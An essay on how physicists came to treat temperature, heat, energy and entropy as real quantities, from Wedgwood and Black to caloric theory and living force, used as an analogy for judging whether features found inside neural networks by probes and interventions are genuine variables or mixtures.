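# How physicists came to recognize energy and entropy as real quantities, and what this offers for reading neural networks

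## What counts as a real quantity, and what is inside a neural network

Energy and entropy are basic quantities of physics. The total energy of an isolated system never changes, and its entropy never falls. Physicists formed both concepts in the nineteenth century, long after engineers and natural philosophers had begun to measure heat, the "living force" of moving bodies and the "motive power" of engines. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models, are in a somewhat similar position. They can find quantities inside a network that predict or alter its behaviour, but often cannot say what those quantities are.

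Deciding whether a quantity is real is difficult because people can measure and use a quantity before anyone knows what it is, and because a clear measurement can correspond to nothing of interest.

The potter Josiah Wedgwood (1730–1795) succeeded in measuring very high temperatures at a time when there was no agreed theoretical concept of temperature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts. He wanted to compare temperatures in kilns so hot that mercury vaporized and glass melted, so no thermometer then known would work. Clay shrinks in great heat, so he measured its shrinkage, set zero at red heat, and assumed that equal amounts of contraction meant equal steps of temperature. His scale did not overlap with the mercury scale anywhere, yet he and his readers felt sure that both measured the same property. They had some grounds for this, because longer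 heating made things hotter in both ranges, and a very hot object left in cold air came down to everyday temperatures.

These rough links were good enough to expose errors. Wedgwood later converted his scale to Fahrenheit, using the expansion of silver to connect his clay scale to the mercury one, and arrived at figures such as 21,877 °F for his air furnace. His figures implied that silver's melting point was four and a half times higher than red heat. The chemist John Frederic Daniell needed no theory of temperature to object that this was too high. Anyone who had ruined a silver crucible knew that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat.

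Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, gave the opposite case in *Fundamentals of Concept Formation in Empirical Science* (1952). He defined a person's "hage" as height in millimetres multiplied by age in years. Anyone who measures a person's height and knows their age can calculate it, and two people who do so will agree. A woman of 30 who is 1,700 millimetres tall has a hage of 51,000, and so does a woman of 34 who is 1,500 millimetres tall. But hage appears in no scientific law, and someone who knows only that a woman's hage is 51,000 can infer almost nothing else about her.

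Multiplying two unlike things can produce a real quantity. Momentum is mass times velocity, and it obeys one of the most general laws in physics. A 2-kilogram body moving at 3 metres per second has the same momentum as a 3-kilogram body moving at 2, and a steady opposing force of one newton stops either of them in six seconds. Nobody could tell from the form of the definitions that momentum would be a real quantity and hage would not.

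### Definable, useful, real

People easily confuse three claims about a quantity: that it can be defined, that it is useful for prediction, and that it is real.

A quantity is definable if someone can state a procedure that yields its value. The American physicist Percy Bridgman tried to base the meaning of concepts almost entirely on such procedures. His laboratory reached pressures almost a hundred times higher than anyone had produced before, where every existing gauge failed, and he came to distrust concepts that people applied under new conditions without a way of measuring them there. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Taken literally, this makes hage, a person's height multiplied by their age, as legitimate a quantity as length. As the philosopher Donald Gillies has emphasized, it also makes asking whether a method of measurement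 is valid pointless, because the method cannot fail to measure what it defines.

Bridgman accepted a further consequence, that two methods of measurement give two concepts, so length by ruler and length by light signal are strictly different things. L. J. Russell replied in 1928 that the agreement of two methods would then mean no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler across their chest both reading 37. Green (1992) retells this argument in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*. Bridgman thought that a common property behind two methods should be demonstrated rather than assumed, which seems fair. He later conceded that his 1927 sentence went too far when read out of context. Hempel objected in 1966 that a separate concept for every operation would break science into fragments. On his account a concept also needs "systematic import", meaning laws that connect it to other concepts,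 which hage lacks.

Usefulness for prediction is a separate question, and hage is slightly useful. Among schoolchildren it would predict shoe size and vocabulary rather well, because older children are mostly taller and know more words. Among adults it would lose most of that predictive power. A claim that a quantity is useful therefore always applies to a particular population under particular conditions, even if it doesn't state them.

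Realists and instrumentalists disagree about what it means to call a quantity "real". A realist means that the quantity is part of the world, so it has a value whether or not anyone measures it, and a measurement can get that value wrong. An instrumentalist treats the quantity as a tool for organizing and predicting observations, and thinks there is nothing more to ask once the tool works. Herrmann and Pohlig (2021), in *Which Physical Quantity Deserves the Name "Quantity of Heat"?*, come close to the instrumentalist view when they describe heat as the name of "a variable in a well-working theory" and not as a thing whose nature physicists had to discover. Russell's point about agreement supports the realist, since it is hard to see why independent methods should agree if there is nothing there to measure. The instrumentalist can answer that this agreement is one more regularity to record.

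The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce offered a way around the quarrel in 1878. *Multidimensional Property Supplementation*, a paper on qualitative research methods, quotes a passage in which he held that whoever knows the effects of force knows everything that its existence implies. The question then becomes how many effects a quantity has, how varied they are, and how simply its value determines them, which experiments can answer. Realists and instrumentalists can agree on the answer, though realists will take a good one as evidence of something real and instrumentalists will take it as all there is to say about the quantity.

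### Variables, mixtures and functions of state

A *variable* is a quantity that can take different values and that a law or a computation depends on. The speed of a car is a variable because the braking distance depends on it. A *genuine variable* is one whose value alone determines a wide range of effects in a simple way, so we can predict those effects without knowing what the variable is made of. Air temperature is a genuine variable because it determines whether a pond will freeze and how high the mercury stands in a thermometer, and we don't need to know the speed of any molecule to predict either.

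A *mixture* is a measured quantity that combines two or more variables that have different effects when changed separately. Wind chill, for example, combines temperature and wind speed. It is about the same on a still day at −5 °C as on a day at 2 °C with a 40 km/h wind, and bare skin loses heat at about the same rate on both days. But a water pipe can freeze only on the still day, so you can't predict from wind chill alone whether a pipe could freeze.

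We know the ingredients of wind chill in advance and can measure each with its own instrument. Mixtures are much harder to spot without that knowledge and those instruments. In the 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed measuring a rat's demand for food by withholding food for some hours and then counting how often the rat would cross an electrified grid to reach it. Green objects that this count combines bodily need with tolerance of electric shock. A ravenous rat that hates the shock and a mildly hungry one that hardly minds it might have equal counts, but they would behave quite differently with the current off.

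A quantity can have parts without being a mixture, but momentum shows why the two can be hard to tell apart. The two bodies described above have the same momentum and stop in the same time under the same force, but the lighter, faster one travels nine metres while stopping and the heavier one travels six. Calculating the distance requires another quantity, kinetic energy. Momentum is a genuine variable for an enormous range of effects, but not for all of them. Whether a combination counts as a mixture therefore depends partly on which effects one considers, and people can disagree about what counts as "a wide range".

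A *function of state* is a quantity that a system's present condition fixes, whatever path led there. A hiker's altitude is a function of state, since it depends only on where she is standing. The distance she has walked is not, because two routes to the same summit differ in length. Heat, in the sense of modern textbooks, resembles the distance walked. One can bring a gas to a given temperature and pressure with more heating and less compression, or the other way round. The first law of thermodynamics has the form

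ΔU = Q − W,

where U is the internal energy of the gas, Q the heat that flows in and W the work that the gas does on its surroundings. Many different pairs of Q and W give the same change in U. The gas therefore has a definite U in its final condition, but, as Herrmann and Pohlig stress, there is no value of Q to assign to it, and so no sense in which it contains an amount of Q.

Physicists had good reason to look for functions of state, as the history of energy and entropy will show. But arbitrary quantities can be functions of state too, such as the hiker's altitude multiplied by her shoe size.

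### Activations, features and directions

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Training sets the weights, a large collection of numbers that then stay fixed. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives according to its weights, applies another simple rule, and passes the results on. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes this way while processing an input. A language model produces a list of them at every layer for each word or word fragment in the text. In the simplest usage, a neuron is one position in such a list.

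Anyone who runs a neural network can easily record all of its activations exactly, because they are numbers in a computer's memory. But they can't be sure which of the countless possible combinations of those numbers matter. Wedgwood, by contrast, was confident about the property he was measuring but had only one crude instrument.

A *feature* is a property of the input or the computation that a network is thought to represent, such as a sentence being in French or a request being harmful. The proposed representation is often a *direction*, a weighted combination of activations treated as one quantity. If two neurons have activations 5 and 10, the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has the value 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. An early sign that directions could carry meaning came from Word2Vec, which assigns each word a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and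 adding the list for "woman" gives something close to the list for "queen". According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), there is still no accepted theory of how language models organize meaning. Directions account for some important features, but others, such as the days of the week, can lie on a circle.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One reason is that a network can represent a feature as a pattern spread over many neurons, and each neuron can take part in many patterns. The other is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions (the number of activations in the list) by giving them overlapping directions.

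For example, two neurons can represent three features. Let the two activations be the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point in a plane, and let each feature have an arrow, with the three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We read a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's arrow and adding the results. When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. When two features are present together, their arrows partly cancel, and the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because two are then rarely present together.

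The horizontal neuron in this example has the value 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. It responds to all three, however unrelated they are, so studying that neuron alone would not reveal a single subject. Elhage and colleagues showed in toy models that networks can store sparse features in superposition like this, but the toy models do not establish how much of a large language model works that way.

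### Probes and interventions

Researchers have two basic tools for connecting activations with features. One is a *probe*, a simple model trained to read a chosen property from activations. To build one, a researcher runs the network on inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, and records the activations. She then fits weights so that the weighted sum of the activations separates the two groups, and checks the result on statements not used in the fitting. Hewitt and Manning used a related method to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence from a language model's activations.

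A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from a network, but not that the network uses it. For example, hage is the product of height and age, so log hage equals log height plus log age. If a network kept log height along one direction and log age along another, a probe trained to read log hage would succeed perfectly by adding the two, even if no step of the network's own calculation combined them.

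An *intervention* is a deliberate change to activations, made to see what changes downstream. A researcher might add a multiple of some direction to the activations, or remove the part of the activations that lies along that direction, and let the remaining layers run as usual. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in language models connected with refusing requests. Removing it made refusals much rarer, and adding it made them more common. This result is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that later computation depends on what was changed. But it does not show that what was changed is one thing. In the imaginary network, adding to the activations along the hage direction would raise height and age together, and any output that depended on either would change.

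Probes also need labels, so they can only look for properties that somebody has already thought of. Some other methods don't need labels. One is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. The features these methods find may not match any familiar idea. Pierucci and colleagues separate locating a representation from saying what it means, and suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They argue formally that a network's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. That doesn't show which properties a trained network uses, a question they leave to experiment.

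Suppose a researcher finds a direction that predicts a model's behaviour and changes that behaviour when she pushes on it, but no one can name anything that the inputs activating it have in common. She may be in Wedgwood's position, with a working measure of something nobody yet understands, or she may have found a mixture like hage. How could she tell a real but unfamiliar variable from a mixture?

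## Heat and temperature: how one idea became two quantities

Natural philosophers used thermometers for about a century and a half before any of them clearly distinguished temperature from heat. Temperature is how hot a body is, and a quantity of heat is an amount that one body can pass to another. A cup of boiling water is much hotter than a bath of lukewarm water, but the bath will melt far more ice. People who used a single idea for both were conflating two variables, even though their thermometers responded only to temperature.

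### One idea of heat in Florence

The Accademia del Cimento was a small group of experimenters who worked in Florence between 1657 and 1667. Its patrons, Prince Leopold de' Medici and his brother the Grand Duke Ferdinand II, both took part, and Ferdinand had invented the sealed liquid-in-glass thermometer. On one kind of thermometer the group used, according to Cabinet's *Instruments*, an Oxford teaching page, black buttons marked single degrees, white ones every tenth and blue ones every hundredth. Another kind had a spiral tube with as many as 420 divisions. The academicians admitted that the spirals were not the best means of finding exact proportions of heat and cold, but valued them because the liquid moved through dozens of degrees when someone breathed nearby.

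Many of their experiments concerned freezing. They put liquid in a glass bulb with a long thin neck, stood the bulb in ice and salt, and used a pendulum to time the liquid's rise and fall in the neck. An alcohol thermometer stood in the same icy bath, which to a modern reader is the wrong place, because there it could not show the temperature of the freezing liquid. *Entropy and the Experience of Heat*, a paper on how people form thermal concepts, suggests that the academicians wanted the thermometer to show the force with which cold from the ice and salt acted. The psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey had come to a similar view in "When heat and temperature were one". They found that the academicians thought of heat as a substance made of particles, a quality (hotness) and a force, all at once. The academicians could not decide whether cold was also a substance or only the absence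 of heat.

This idea was good enough for a lot of work. The group studied how solids expand when heated and how water expands when it freezes. They also found that water is densest slightly above its freezing point, which Robert Boyle could not confirm and Robert Hooke refused to believe. They could study all these effects of heat and cold without knowing how much heat was involved.

The limits show up in a 1667 experiment that the academicians left out of their published results. Fenby (1987), in *Heat*, counts it among the earliest attempts at calorimetry, the measurement of quantities of heat. They wanted to find "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted", so they put molten tin into water and measured how much the water warmed. But the rise depends on the amounts of tin and water as well as on how hot the tin was. By modern values, the tin gives off more than half of the heat while it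 is solidifying, before it has cooled at all. Only someone with separate concepts of heat and temperature would see that the experiment measures a quantity of heat, and that working out the tin's temperature from it takes several corrections.

The concept may not have been the only obstacle. Boschiero's *Natural philosophical contention inside the Accademia del Cimento* uses unpublished letters to argue that the members built only experiments they could interpret as supporting their own natural philosophy. That could explain why they never took up some questions. It doesn't obviously explain the tin, where no doctrine seems to have been at stake.

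The invention of the thermometer did little by itself to change the concept of temperature. The word had meant a balance or blend, for instance of hot and cold, and for more than a century most observers kept reporting how the liquor in the glass had moved. In 1753 the *Pennsylvania Gazette* still wrote that the liquor, not the temperature, had risen thirty degrees.

Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, gives the thermometer a larger role. He argues that its first users thought it measured how warm things feel, and then ran into puzzles. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo found that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, though it feels colder in summer. In 1710 someone blew air at a thermometer with a bellows that had been standing beside it, and the reading did not change, although a draught feels cool. In Norsen's view, people worked through such cases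 and so came to conceive of temperature as one of several causes of felt warmth. Both accounts can be largely right, because these puzzles separated temperature from sensation but not from heat. Norsen dates the completion of the separation from heat to the mid-eighteenth century, with Joseph Black.

### What Black saw in an old experiment

Black (1728–1799) taught chemistry and medicine at Glasgow and then at Edinburgh. He started from measurements with thermometers, which showed that objects left together in an unheated room all reach the same temperature. The Dutch professors Herman Boerhaave and Pieter van Musschenbroek had concluded that equal volumes of these objects then hold equal quantities of heat, so that a cubic foot of gold holds as much as a cubic foot of feathers. Black objected that they were confusing the quantity of heat with its intensity, because two pounds of water must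 hold twice as much heat as one pound at the same temperature.

Many also thought that the heat needed to warm a body is proportional to its quantity of matter. Mercury is more than 13 times as dense as water, so by this rule a pint of mercury would need more than 13 times as much heat as a pint of water for the same rise in temperature.

An experiment that contradicted both opinions was already decades old. In the 1720s the instrument maker Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit had stirred together water and mercury at different temperatures, at Boerhaave's request. To make the result plainer, Black, in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry*, put it into round numbers:

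| What goes in | Final reading |
|---|---|
| Water at 100°, equal measure of water at 150° | 125° |
| Water at 100°, equal measure of mercury at 150° | 120° |
| Mercury at 100°, equal measure of water at 150° | 130° |
| Three measures of mercury and two of water, one at 100° and the other at 150° | 125° |

In the second row the mercury cools by 30 degrees and the water warms by only 20. If the water gains all the heat that the mercury loses, then

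(heat per degree for mercury) × 30 = (heat per degree for water) × 20,

and a measure of mercury needs two-thirds as much heat per degree as a measure of water. Black said that mercury has less "capacity" for heat. The modern term is specific heat when the comparison is between equal weights. In the last row the extra mercury makes up for its smaller capacity, so the final reading is midway whichever liquid starts hotter.

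The two-thirds figure was not very accurate. Mercury needs a little less than half as much heat as the same volume of water, so the second row should read about 116. But either figure rules out equal heat in equal volumes, and rules out heat in proportion to density even more decisively. Black also had separate evidence from George Martine, a Scottish physician who had set equal volumes of water and mercury before a fire around 1740. If heat were proportional to density, the mercury should have warmed 13 or 14 times more slowly than the water. It warmed almost twice as fast, and it also cooled faster in a stream of cold air. Black thought the agreement with Fahrenheit's result remarkable. Both experiments show that mercury needs less heat than water, but they agree only roughly on how much less.

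Boerhaave printed Fahrenheit's result in his textbook and concluded from it that heat spreads in proportion to volume, although Fahrenheit had needed three measures of mercury to balance two of water. Black got a new result from published data by allowing for two quantities where his predecessors had one. Fenby observes that Black's innovations did not rest on his own experiments.

But Black had no instrument that measured quantity of heat. He assumed that the water gains the heat that the mercury loses, and he could calculate nothing without this assumption. In its favour, he could point out that a single number for each substance then predicts how it will behave when mixed in any proportion and at any pair of temperatures. Other experimenters, among them James Watt and Black's student William Irvine, went on to measure many such numbers, and the first table of specific heats appeared in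 1780. Nobody compiled a similar table for Hempel's hage, height multiplied by age, because there was nothing further to predict from it.

The *Lectures* should be read with some care as evidence about Black himself. He published nothing on heat, and his former pupil John Robison edited the book after his death. Fenby warns of Robison's prejudices and recommends the notes students took.

### Heat that does not move the thermometer

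When Black began lecturing in Glasgow in 1757, everyone he knew of believed that a solid at its melting point needs only a very little more heat to become liquid. He saw from ordinary winters that this was wrong. If it were true, a thaw would melt whole snowfields within minutes, and the floods would sweep everything away. But snow can take weeks to melt, and a thatched ice-house keeps some of its ice until the end of summer. We can tell that heat is entering the ice all that time because ice chills a hand that touches it and cold air streams down from it. Yet a thermometer in the meltwater gives the same reading as one held against the ice. Black called the heat that goes in without raising the temperature *latent heat*.

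Fahrenheit had also found that water kept very still in a small vessel can cool to six or eight degrees Fahrenheit below the freezing point and remain liquid. When someone shakes it, feathers of ice shoot through it, and the thermometer rises to the freezing point. On the old view, water freezes because it loses a little more heat, which makes this warming hard to explain. Black explained that the water turning to ice gives up its latent heat and warms the rest. By his figures, about one-twentieth of the water would have to freeze to warm it by seven degrees, which is consistent with his report that only a small part froze.

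Black and his students first measured latent heat about five years after he began to lecture on it. In one experiment they hung equal weights of ice-cold water and ice in a warm room. The water warmed by about 14 °F an hour, and the ice took about ten hours to melt. If both took in heat at the same rate, the ice had absorbed enough to warm the same weight of water by 140 °F.

In another experiment, they put ice into an equal weight of boiling water, and the mixture settled at 50 °F. The hot water had cooled from 212 to 50, a fall of 162 degrees. Warming the melted ice from 32 to 50 accounted for 18 of these degrees, and melting it accounted for the other 144. Black also reports adding ice to an equal quantity of water at 176 °F and ending with water at the freezing point, which again gives 144 degrees for the melting.

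The modern value is about 144. The agreement between the methods is impressive because they could go wrong in different ways. The first relies on a clock and on the assumption that ice and water absorb heat at the same rate, while the others rely on neither.

Latent heat was a more serious problem for the old idea of heat than the mercury experiment had been. After that experiment, someone could still have used a thermometer to measure heat, with a separate conversion factor for each substance. Latent heat rules this out even for water alone, because a pound of ice and a pound of water can both be at 32 °F, yet melting the ice takes a large amount of heat. The old idea had therefore mixed two quantities, temperature and amount of heat.

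Black made the same argument about boiling. If water at its boiling point needed only a trace more heat to become steam, a kettle would explode when it boiled. He timed how long water on a stove took to boil and then to boil away, and the steam stayed at the temperature of the boiling water. He and Irvine later condensed steam in a known weight of cold water and got a latent heat about 15 per cent too low. Watt, who wanted the figure for his work on steam engines, got a more accurate value.

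### Checking a thermometer without a true temperature

All of these calculations treat degrees as equal steps. A fall of 30 degrees and a rise of 20 can be compared only if a degree near 150 is the same size as a degree near 100, and thermometer makers could not show that it was. They usually marked the tube at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between evenly, which assumes that mercury expands evenly as the temperature rises. Checking this would require comparing the mercury's volume with the true temperature, which takes a thermometer already known to be right.

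Measuring temperature was a practical problem because thermometers filled with different liquids give different readings. Alcohol and mercury thermometers that match at both fixed points differ by several degrees halfway between them, so at least one must be wrong. Even the fixed points were in doubt, since many people in the eighteenth century believed that water froze at a lower temperature in cold countries. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, an essay on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Granados Mateo asks what had to become stable before anyone could assign a number to how hot something is.

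The usual eighteenth-century check on a thermometer was to mix equal amounts of hot and cold water and see whether it settled midway between the two starting readings. Black and several others tried this. Mercury thermometers passed, but those using some other liquids failed. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) argues that Black's work made it possible to distinguish a thermometer, whose degrees measure differences, from a thermoscope, which only ranks bodies from colder to hotter. Quantity of heat would help because it gives a second scale against which to compare the degrees.

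The check is still circular, though less directly. It assumes that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whether it is cold or hot, and testing that assumption requires a thermometer with equal degrees. If hot water needed more heat per degree, the final temperature would lie above the midpoint, and a perfect thermometer would fail the check. Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace thought it very probable that specific heats rise with temperature.

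In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. According to Chang, Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. If a body has a single temperature, two thermometers built on the same principle should give the same reading. If they don't, that type of thermometer is unreliable, and a physicist can tell this without a theory of heat or a better thermometer.

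Mercury thermometers did badly on this test. Regnault made them from different kinds of glass and calibrated them at the same fixed points, but at high temperatures their readings differed by several degrees because each kind of glass expands differently. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when he filled them with air of different densities. Air expands about twenty times as much as mercury for the same warming, so the glass's expansion affects the reading far less.

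Regnault's test can rule out a thermometer but cannot show that one is correct. If air expanded unevenly, all air thermometers would be wrong in the same way and would still agree. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had worked in Regnault's laboratory and knew how good the measurements were. Yet in 1848 he called the scale in use "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", as *A History of Thermodynamics* (Saslow, 2020) reports. He looked to the theory of engines for an absolute temperature that would not depend on any one material. Regnault's test also checks the instrument, not the quantity, so careful measurements of hage would pass it too. Temperature had further support because it determined which way heat would flow between any two bodies, whatever they were made of.

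### Caloric, and the assumption that failed

Black leaned towards thinking that heat is a substance but preferred not to commit himself, and he stressed that one could measure it either way. Lavoisier went further. He held that heat is a fluid, later named *caloric*, and in 1789 he listed it among the chemical elements. Caloric had no detectable weight, and many supposed that its particles repelled one another while ordinary matter attracted them. Most importantly, no process created or destroyed it. In this theory, liquid water is ice combined with caloric, and steam is water combined with more caloric. Latent heat is caloric in a bound state, where it has no effect on a thermometer.

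The theory lasted nearly seventy-five years, and it was reasonable, because everything in Black's mixing experiments looked like a conserved substance moving from one place to another. In the winter of 1782–83 Lavoisier and Laplace applied that idea in the ice calorimeter, which measured heat by how much ice it melted. Johan Carl Wilcke in Stockholm had already thought of using snow. *An Essay on Heat*, a notice of their memoir from 1783, explains why he gave up: the meltwater was hard to collect, bodies took a long time to give out their heat, and the surrounding air also melted the snow. Lavoisier and Laplace surrounded the measuring ice with an outer jacket of ice, so that heat from the room melted only the jacket. A pound of iron cooling in the calorimeter from the boiling point of water to the freezing point would melt about two ounces of ice. They used the instrument to measure specific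 heats, the heat of chemical reactions, and the heat given off by a guinea pig.

None of this required heat to be a fluid. In the same memoir, Lavoisier and Laplace described the rival view that heat is the "living force" (mass times velocity squared) of the invisible motions of particles. Physicists of the time generally believed that living force was conserved too, so both views gave the same calculations. The calorimeter's success was therefore evidence only for what the two views had in common, and could not show which was right.

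The caloric theory's most impressive result concerned the speed of sound. Isaac Newton had calculated that sound travels through air at about 290 metres per second, but the measured speed is about 340. He had assumed that the air stays at the same temperature as the sound passes. Laplace argued that the compressions are too quick for caloric to escape. In his account, squeezing the air makes some of its latent caloric sensible, which warms the air. The warming makes the air resist compression more than Newton had assumed, and sound travels faster through a stiffer medium.

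Laplace did not explain his derivation fully, but *Entropy and the Experience of Heat* offers a plausible reconstruction. Suppose a sound wave squeezes some air slightly, and no caloric enters or leaves. If the air contains a definite amount of caloric in each condition, one can calculate the result from an imaginary detour to the same end. First cool the air at constant pressure until it has shrunk to its new volume, then heat it at constant volume until it reaches its new pressure. The caloric put back must equal the caloric taken out, so

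K_p ΔT₁ + K_V ΔT₂ = 0,

where K_p and K_V are the heat capacities of the air at constant pressure and at constant volume, and ΔT₁ and ΔT₂ are the temperature changes in the two steps. For a gas that obeys the usual law relating pressure, volume and temperature, ΔT₁ is proportional to p ΔV and ΔT₂ to V Δp. Substituting these gives

Δp/p = −(K_p/K_V) × ΔV/V.

For air the ratio K_p/K_V is about 1.4. Squeezing the air by 1 per cent therefore raises its pressure by 1.4 per cent, where Newton's assumption gives 1 per cent. The speed of sound is proportional to the square root of this stiffness. Multiplying Newton's figure by √1.4, or about 1.18, therefore gives the measured speed. Physicists still use Laplace's formula.

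Irvine reasoned that if a body contains a definite amount of heat, there should be a temperature at which it contains none, and he thought he could calculate it. He assumed that a substance's capacity for heat stays the same at all temperatures unless it melts or boils. The total heat in a body is then its capacity multiplied by its temperature above the true zero, and latent heat is the extra needed to fill the larger capacity of the liquid. Suppose that ice has nine-tenths of the capacity of water. Melting ice takes enough heat to warm the same weight of water by 144 degrees, and this has to equal one-tenth of the distance down to the true zero, which would then lie 1,440 degrees Fahrenheit below the freezing point.

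The Finnish chemist Johan Gadolin used this method on ice and water and put the zero at about −1,400 °F. Adair Crawford, a physician who had attended Irvine's lectures, used the burning of hydrogen in oxygen and got about −1,500 °F. Crawford thought the agreement gave "the utmost reason to believe" that the zero was the same for all bodies. Both figures were far too low, since absolute zero is about −460 °F, and Fenby calls their agreement fortuitous.

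This agreement was weaker evidence than Black had for latent heat, although in both cases two different methods gave nearly the same number. Irvine's method divides by the small difference between the heat capacities of water and ice. If ice has 0.85 of the capacity of water instead of 0.9, the zero moves from 1,440 degrees below freezing to 960. With measurements as rough as theirs, Gadolin and Crawford could have got almost any figure. Black's figure for latent heat, by contrast, hardly changes when one of his readings is off by a degree or two. Lavoisier and Laplace understood the problem. Their own five estimates of the zero differed widely, but changing the specific heats by one part in forty would have reconciled them, so they concluded that their results neither supported Irvine's theory nor counted against it.

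The assumption that a body contains a definite amount of heat was false. Laplace wrote the heat in a gas as a function of its pressure and volume, but Saslow points out that no such function exists, because heat is not a function of state. Friction was also hard to reconcile with the assumption. Black knew that heavy machinery produces heat when its parts rub together, and James Joule's experiments in the 1840s later showed how much heat a given amount of work yields.

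The theory worked in calorimetry because the pressure in a calorimeter hardly changes. Herrmann and Pohlig note that at constant pressure the heat that enters a body equals the change in its enthalpy, H = U + pV, where U is the internal energy, p the pressure and V the volume. Enthalpy is a function of state, so the body behaves as if it held a store of heat. The theory also worked for sound. The detour and the direct squeeze require slightly different amounts of heat, but the difference is of the order of ΔpΔV, the product of two small changes. Ordinary sounds change the pressure of the air by less than one part in a hundred thousand, so the error is negligible.

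The caloric theorists had therefore tested their assumption mostly where it was true or nearly true. The assumption fails when a gas undergoes large changes in pressure and volume and then returns to its initial state, as it does in an engine. Some later physicists have argued that caloric was partly what we now call entropy, which would make the theory's success even less surprising.

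## Energy: how partial measures became one conserved quantity

From the 1680s to the 1740s, natural philosophers argued over how to measure the "force" of a moving body. Followers of René Descartes used mass times speed, mv. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and his followers used mass times the square of speed, mv², which they called *living force*. Most people on both sides assumed that a moving body has a single force, so at most one side could be right.

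In 1686 Leibniz used falling bodies to argue that a moving body's force is measured by mv². Lifting one pound by four feet takes as much effort as lifting four pounds by one foot, so he reasoned that the two weights should have equal force when they land. Speed grows as the square root of the height fallen, so the light weight lands twice as fast as the heavy one. If the heavy weight's speed is 1, mv is 2 for the light weight and 4 for the heavy one, but mv² is 4 for both.

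The Dutch professor Willem 's Gravesande tested this in 1722 by dropping brass balls of equal size but different weight into soft clay. The dents were equally deep when the heights were inversely proportional to the weights. A 1-kilogram ball falling 3 metres makes the same dent as a 3-kilogram ball falling 1 metre. The balls land at about 7.7 and 4.4 metres per second, so mv is 7.7 for the light ball and 13.3 for the heavy one, while mv² is about 59 for both. 's Gravesande had favoured mv until then, but he switched to mv² after this result.

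Supporters of mv answered that he had ignored time. The clay resists both balls with about the same force, but the heavy ball takes 1.7 times as long to stop, which is the ratio of the two values of mv. In modern terms, a steady force F that stops a body in a time t and a distance d satisfies

F × t = mv and F × d = ½mv².

Both sides therefore had a real quantity, momentum (mv) for the stopping time and kinetic energy (½mv²) for the stopping distance. Unlike the Florentine academicians, who had a single idea of heat, they had exact formulas for both quantities, but they wrongly supposed that only one could be called "force".

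Jean d'Alembert dismissed the dispute in 1743 as a quarrel about words. He was right about the word "force", but momentum and living force behave differently. When two equal lumps of clay collide head-on at the same speed, they stop dead. Their total momentum is zero before and after the collision because their momenta are opposite, but their living force disappears. Leibniz thought it had passed into the small parts of the bodies, as when someone changes large coins into small ones, but he had no way to measure it there.

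### Lagrange's equation and where it stopped

Joseph-Louis Lagrange derived an exact law for living force in his *Analytical Mechanics* (1788). Katzir (2019), in *Employment Before Formulation*, a history of conservation arguments before the energy principle, gives it as

Σ m(u²/2 + Π) = F,

where m is the mass of each body, u is its speed, Π depends on the forces and on where the bodies are, and F is a constant. For a stone near the ground, Π is about 9.8 times its height in metres. A 1-kilogram stone 20 metres up starts with 0 for the first term and 196 for the second. Halfway down it has 98 of each, and just before landing it has 196 and 0.

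Lagrange treated the constant sum of what we now call kinetic and potential energy as a theorem useful for certain problems, such as the motion of planets. As Katzir points out, he did not think of the sum as the amount of something that persists, and the living force itself changes as a stone falls.

The theorem also applies only when forces depend solely on the positions of the bodies, which rules out friction. Dragging a sledge to the same spot takes more work by a longer route, so the work cannot be calculated from position alone. Collisions between perfectly hard bodies were another exception, because such bodies cannot be compressed and so cannot rebound. Lagrange believed that the basic particles of matter were perfectly hard, and writers on mechanics kept this assumption into the 1820s. They therefore believed that collisions in nature constantly destroyed living force.

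### Results from a principle nobody had stated

Katzir found that between the late 1810s and the 1840s several researchers used conservation arguments outside mechanics to reach new results. They wrote variously of living force, motion, power or action, and often did not define their terms.

Augustin Fresnel's work on light is a good example because we can follow his calculations. Fresnel was developing the theory that light is a wave in an elastic medium, the ether. In 1818 the mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson challenged him on it. Poisson had shown that for sound, the reflected and transmitted waves together carry the living force of the incoming wave. He doubted that the same result could be derived from the wave theory of light when light strikes a surface at an angle.

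For light that strikes glass head-on, the problem resembles a collision between two elastic balls. Suppose that light travels 1.5 times more slowly in glass than in air. In Fresnel's theory the wave then sets 1.5 times as much ether moving in the glass, as if a ball of mass 1 and speed 1 had hit a ball of mass 1.5 at rest. Let the velocities after the collision be r for the reflected part and t for the transmitted part. Conservation of momentum and of living force require

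r + 1.5t = 1 and r² + 1.5t² = 1.

The solution is r = −0.2 and t = 0.8. The minus sign means that the first ball bounces back. The reflected wave carries 0.2² = 0.04 of the living force, and a glass surface does reflect about 4 per cent of the light that strikes it head-on. Thomas Young had used a similar collision in 1817 to argue that brightness must be proportional to the square of the velocity. If mass times speed measured brightness, the reflected and transmitted light would add up to 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4 times the incoming light.

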